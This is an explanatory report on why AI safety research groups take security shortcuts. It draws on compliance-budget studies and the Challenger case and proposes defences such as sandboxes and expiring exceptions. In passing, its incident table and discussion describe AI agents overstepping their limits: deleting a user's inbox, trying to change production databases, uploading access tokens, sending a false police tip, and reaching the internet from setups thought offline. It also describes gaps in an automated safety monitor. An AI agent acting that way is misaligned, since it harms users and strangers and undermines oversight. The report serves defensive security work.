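Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies for *The Compliance Budget* and concluded that people weigh the benefits of complying against the drawbacks, for themselves and their employer. In their account, people will put up with only so much effort for security, and each demand uses up some of it. People may therefore ignore a rule that looks trivial because they already have twenty others to follow. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide deck that draws on this work, adds that perceived effort matters more than effort measured by someone else. The 17 interviews suggest that this limit exists but can't show how large it is.

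Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ignoring security advice can be rational. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. The average user then loses six minutes a year, so a precaution that takes more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does.

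A precaution is generally worth taking only if it costs less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is the reduction in the yearly probability of harm and *H* is the size of the harm. Suppose a researcher's time is worth $100 an hour and a stolen key would cost the group $82,000, as in the case from Mexico. Setting a spending limit takes five minutes, or about $8, so it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by one in ten thousand. A sign-in procedure that takes six researchers ten minutes each on 230 working days costs $23,000 a year, so it would have to lower the same chance by 28 percentage points to pay for itself.

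Herley accepts that strong passwords are better than weak ones. His figures describe consumers, whose banks usually refund what a thief takes. A researcher may not bear the loss either, for example if a donor supplies the credits or an agent damages a stranger's website. Skipping the precaution can then be rational for the researcher but bad for everyone else.

### How an accepted risk becomes normal

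The office studies are about people who break rules, but *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how an organisation can have an accident while following its rules. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, because the rubber O-rings that sealed its boosters failed. A presidential commission described managers who had broken rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan, a sociologist, chose the case as an example of misconduct, but then found in NASA's documents (over 122,000 pages were available to her) that the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules.

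After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each of the year's remaining flights. The Challenger commission took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.

Vaughan found the same five steps repeated from one launch to the next. Engineers saw a sign of danger, such as an eroded seal. NASA officially acknowledged it, the engineers analysed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage NASA had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

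She gives two reasons why nobody stopped it. Managers and engineers both treated compromises between cost, schedule and safety as an ordinary part of engineering. Warnings also weakened on their way up, because thick packages of charts and day-long arguments had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam struck its wing, and investigators reported findings similar to those on *Challenger*. A woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

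Vaughan studied one organisation and already knew the outcome, so her study can't show how common the pattern is. But she moved away from the explanation she had expected because of the evidence, which makes her account more convincing.

AISI's incident partly resembles NASA's, because a judgement about earlier models carried over to a more capable one. But NASA had damaged seals to examine, and AISI does not appear to have had a comparable warning. METR's theft is a closer match for how people stop noticing warnings, since staff had seen so many spurious errors that the real ones looked ordinary.

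### Approving without reading

Coding agents can use up the compliance budget quickly, because they can ask for permission hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

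Many users avoid permission requests altogether. By June 2026, about 5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for a language such as Python. The second kind is broader than it looks, because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission requests.

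In auto mode, a separate model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. The testers had refused only six of those it let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A researcher with a year of data at stake would presumably pay more attention. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

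Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. This suggests that people are more likely to think about a question when it is infrequent and concerns the whole task, although the figure doesn't measure vigilance, since a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. A small group could let an agent run freely inside a good sandbox and require it to ask for approval only before opening the network, spending more money or publishing something.

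### What is different about alignment research

**Safeguards are off by design.** AISI and Irregular both ran their tests without them. After enough such experiments, researchers may come to see a model without safeguards as ordinary equipment, although it needs stronger containment than a model with them.

**Fictional tests feel harmless.** Someone who believes that the company and its customers are invented, and that the prompt describes a simulation, has little reason to spend an hour testing the firewall. In the Irregular cases, people held this belief for months because nothing required them to check it.

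**Agents need wide access to be useful.** Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. When permissions are too narrow, the task fails within minutes and the researcher widens them. Excessive permissions don't stop the task from working, so nobody notices them until something goes wrong, as with the deletions in Yue's inbox.

**Model releases set the deadlines.** Irregular gets only a few days to run its tests. Unlike NASA, which could postpone a launch, an outside evaluator usually can't delay a company's release, and results that come a week late may not influence the decision.

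**Donated credits hide the cost of misuse.** METR received no bill that could have alarmed anyone. Free credits also give people less reason to set a limit, since whoever sets it saves no money.

These explanations fit individual cases, but the cases can't show how common each pressure is. A survey of safety researchers, like the one Adams and Sasse ran in offices, would test this better.

### How often was convenience the cause?

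The table gives a rough count of the incidents described so far by cause. A shortcut means somebody skipped an available precaution to save time, money or trouble. A misunderstanding means people believed something false about their setup. A considered choice is a risk that somebody deliberately accepted and did not revisit in time. A software flaw is a fault in a program or service that people relied on. Incidents that needed two causes count as mixtures. The theft from the three developers in Mexico is not in the table because it isn't clear how the thief got their key.

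| Incident | Who was involved | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop, 2024 | Head of a small nonprofit, on his own computers | Shortcut | An agent with administrator rights and nobody watching |
| AI Village emails, 2025 | Small nonprofit | Considered choice | Open-ended behaviour was what the project studied |
| Yue's inbox, 2026 | Employee of a large company, using her own setup | Mixture | Full access where read-only would do; automatic summarising lost an instruction |
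| Grigorev's course platform, 2026 | Small course provider | Mixture | A shared setup to save a few dollars; confusion over an old file |
| METR's stolen key, 2026 | Nonprofit | Mixture | A key in a public app that nobody had reviewed; a login check that failed open |
| LiteLLM's malicious versions, March 2026 | Software project and its users | Mixture | A compromised security tool; users who took the newest version automatically |
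| PocketOS's database, 2026 | Company | Mixture | A token for the whole account within reach; an API that deleted data immediately |
| METR's transcript viewer, 2026 | Nonprofit | Software flaw | A bug in the query route, made worse by misfiled data |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Large laboratory | Software flaw | Flaws in a shared package store |
| Break-ins from networks thought to be offline, 2026 | Startup and three large companies | Misunderstanding | Each side was wrong about internet access |
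| False police tip, 2026 | Large laboratory | Considered choice | Live websites, with a list of forbidden actions that had a gap |
| AISI's hacking tests, 2026 | Government institute | Considered choice | Open access that had seemed acceptable for earlier models |

Shortcuts contributed to six of the twelve incidents and were the only cause of one. Of the other six, three resulted from considered choices, two from software flaws alone, and one from a misunderstanding.

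Several of these classifications are debatable. PocketOS and many LiteLLM users may not have realised they were taking a risk, and excluding those two cases lowers the count from six to four. Sage and Anthropic both relied on written instructions where an enforced limit would have worked, and calling that a shortcut raises the count from six to eight. The total could also rise from 12 to 17 if the break-ins from networks thought to be offline are counted as six incidents (four at Anthropic and one each at OpenAI and Meta) instead of one. The share of incidents involving shortcuts therefore ranges from 4 in 17 to 8 in 12, or about a quarter to two thirds. Convenience is clearly a recurring cause, but the evidence doesn't support calling it the main one.

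None of the six shortcut cases comes from tests that a large laboratory or government institute ran itself. This may be because someone working alone can take a shortcut without anybody objecting, which would put small groups at greater risk. But it may also reflect how people write about their mistakes. Grigorev admitted that he wanted to save a few dollars. A company with lawyers and customers is more likely to attribute a mistake to a misunderstanding, as Irregular did, though time pressure may well have contributed in that case.

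The table also lists only disclosed incidents and omits groups that took the same shortcuts without harm. Suppose nine in ten agent setups involve some shortcut. If shortcuts made no difference to safety, about nine in ten incidents would involve one too, so finding shortcuts in half of the incidents would not show that they are dangerous. Evidence against a particular shortcut has to come from how the harm happened. For example, the thief in the METR incident could not have taken a key that wasn't on the machine.

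Hindsight can also mislead people who classify incidents from published accounts. The *Challenger* commission, for example, saw rule-breaking in decisions that NASA's staff had considered routine.

### When a group may accept a risk

Security controls also do harm when they take time away from research. If four researchers each lose an hour a week to them, the group loses about 200 hours a year, or five weeks of one person's work. A group could decide that an experiment with a public model and dummy data isn't worth that much protection.

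In *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* (2026), an administrator of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, wrote that the site's small team makes many choices that "marginally favor speed over security", and largely endorsed those choices. The post lists what a breach could expose, including email addresses, private messages, unpublished drafts and voting histories. It advises users not to put highly sensitive information in drafts or messages, and to replace any key they have ever stored there. The team had no immediate plans to change anything, although it might pay for a full code audit if audits became cheap enough.

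The administrator argues that LessWrong is not a valuable target, because a thief would most likely scan the database for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and ignore the rest. Disclosing the shortcut is much better than not mentioning it, because users can then decide what to write in future. But the site generally doesn't delete users' data on request, so people who wrote something years ago bear part of the risk without having agreed to it.

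The writer Gwern replied that the post was too complacent. Leaks are irreversible, and he expected openly available models to match the best private ones within about a year, which would allow mass attacks without any safeguards. He proposed emailing users a copy of their old private messages, then deleting the originals from the site. One of the operators thought users would dislike this and put the chance of someone publishing the messages below 5%. Another commenter suggested adopting Gwern's plan if other platforms' private messages began to leak, and the response was favourable. Agreeing on a trigger like this keeps a group from accepting a risk indefinitely just because nobody revisits the decision.

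Shonaldmann supports Gwern's general point, drawing on Latacora's work with startups. Shonaldmann reports that attackers used to take days to turn a published demonstration of a flaw into real attacks, and now often take hours. Attackers also use AI to move through a network after they get in. Latacora therefore recommends that companies with a handful of employees adopt controls it once considered necessary only at 50 to 200 employees. Latacora sells security services, but its reasoning fits Herley's formula. If AI makes attacks cheaper, small targets become worth attacking, the yearly probability of harm rises, and a precaution that wasn't worth ten minutes in 2009 may be worth it now.

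AI also makes some defences cheaper. LessWrong's team has found vulnerabilities by using recent models to check its own code, and AISI spent little on model fees when it searched its own platform for them. Groups should therefore redo the calculation about once a year and whenever much stronger models come out.

A group can accept risks to its own work, but it needs to do more when others could also be harmed. If a company has lent it a model, the group needs to tell the company about the risks. If an agent could reach strangers, the group needs to keep the agent contained.

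### Make the safe setup the quickest one

Suppose the engineer in the six-person group writes a command called "new-run". It starts a rented server with a gVisor sandbox, turns the network off, fetches a project key with a $50 limit, and deletes the server the next morning after copying out the logs. Doing all this by hand takes 40 minutes, while running an agent directly on a laptop takes five. If the command takes two minutes, a researcher in a hurry will use the sandbox without thinking about security.

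Kirlappos and colleagues found some support for this approach. Nineteen of their 118 interviewees said they behaved securely because a control took almost no effort or was part of something they had to do anyway. One worked in a new wing where nobody had a fixed desk, so people would have to clear their desks every evening. These interviewees were a minority, and they were describing their own behaviour.

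Anthropic's data are consistent with this. Among the flagged sessions it examined, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans also submitted about 25% more code changes. Users weren't randomly assigned in either comparison, so those who chose auto mode may have differed in other ways. Of the four measures discussed here, this one still has the best evidence, although none of it comes from small safety groups.

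A group can find out where its controls are too slow by asking everyone which rule they most often work around. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend treating workarounds as information about what staff need rather than just suppressing them. If researchers keep pasting keys into chat, the password manager is probably too awkward. The compliance budget is also a reason to remove a rule whenever the group adds one. Requiring approval for every command inside a closed sandbox is a good rule to drop first, because people hardly read the requests and the sandbox already limits the damage.

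### Give every exception an end

Some experiments need a temporary exception, such as network access for three days. The person who grants it should set an expiry time at the start, and the computer should enforce it. For example, a timer on the host can remove the firewall rule that allows the connection at the set time, such as 6 p.m. on Friday. Nobody has to remember to close the network, and keeping it open takes more effort than letting it close.

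An end date isn't enough by itself. NASA's waivers covered one flight at a time, but a manager signed a new one before each launch and nobody fixed the seals. At each renewal, the group should compare its setup with the original rule rather than with the previous exception. A second renewal could require the group to fix the underlying problem or openly change the rule. All exceptions should also end when the group switches models, whatever their end dates, because what was safe for the old model may not be safe for the new one.

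The evidence for expiry dates is indirect. *Challenger* and the AISI tests show how people can keep accepting a risk after their reasons for accepting it no longer apply, but neither case shows whether expiry dates prevent this.

### Review things before they go public

METR now reviews public apps, and the best evidence for this practice is the theft of a METR key. That is only one case, and a review done while the login still worked might have missed the fault.

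In Vaughan's account, NASA's top reviewers confirmed earlier decisions because they depended on summaries by the people whose work they were reviewing. A reviewer in a small group should therefore open the app, download the dataset or search the code rather than read a description of it. Approval fatigue will probably be less of a problem for these reviews than for approving an agent's commands, because a small group might publish something twice a month, while an agent's commands might need approval a hundred times a day. Two people who built an app together can ask a friend at another group to test it, since an outside test needs only the web address.

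### Write down the near misses

METR logs confidentiality slips and near misses and holds short discussions of what happened and why. Staff can report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, and METR recognises people who handle confidential information carefully. A repeated slip suggests that a rule depends too much on memory.

In a small group, the log can be a shared document with a few lines for each event:

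| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened? | A researcher started an agent on a laptop that was still logged in to the website |
| What prevented harm? | A colleague noticed after ten minutes |
| Why was it tempting? | The research server was full, and a draft was due that evening |
| What will change? | "new-run" can start a second server, up to $20 a day |
| Who will do it, and by when? | The engineer, by Thursday |

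The third question is the most useful, because "be more careful" doesn't answer it. Researchers will also report more honestly if the director's own mistakes are in the log. Anonymity isn't a realistic alternative in a group of four, because everyone will know who made each mistake.

METR doesn't report whether its log has reduced the number of slips. The log was in use in February 2026, a month before the theft, but it covered confidentiality rather than exposed machines, so the theft is weak evidence of whether the log works. Anthropic keeps a similar internal log of its agents' mishaps, which include an attempt to change a production database and the upload of an engineer's access token to a shared cluster. It adapted examples from that log to illustrate what auto mode should block. A small group could likewise turn each near miss into a test that its sandbox has to pass.

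In a study by Kirlappos and colleagues, 21 employees said that knowing about earlier breaches affected how they saw the need for security. The study also found that staff were willing to report security problems, but that the company appeared to ignore their reports. If a group's log fills with problems that nobody fixes, its members will probably stop writing in it.
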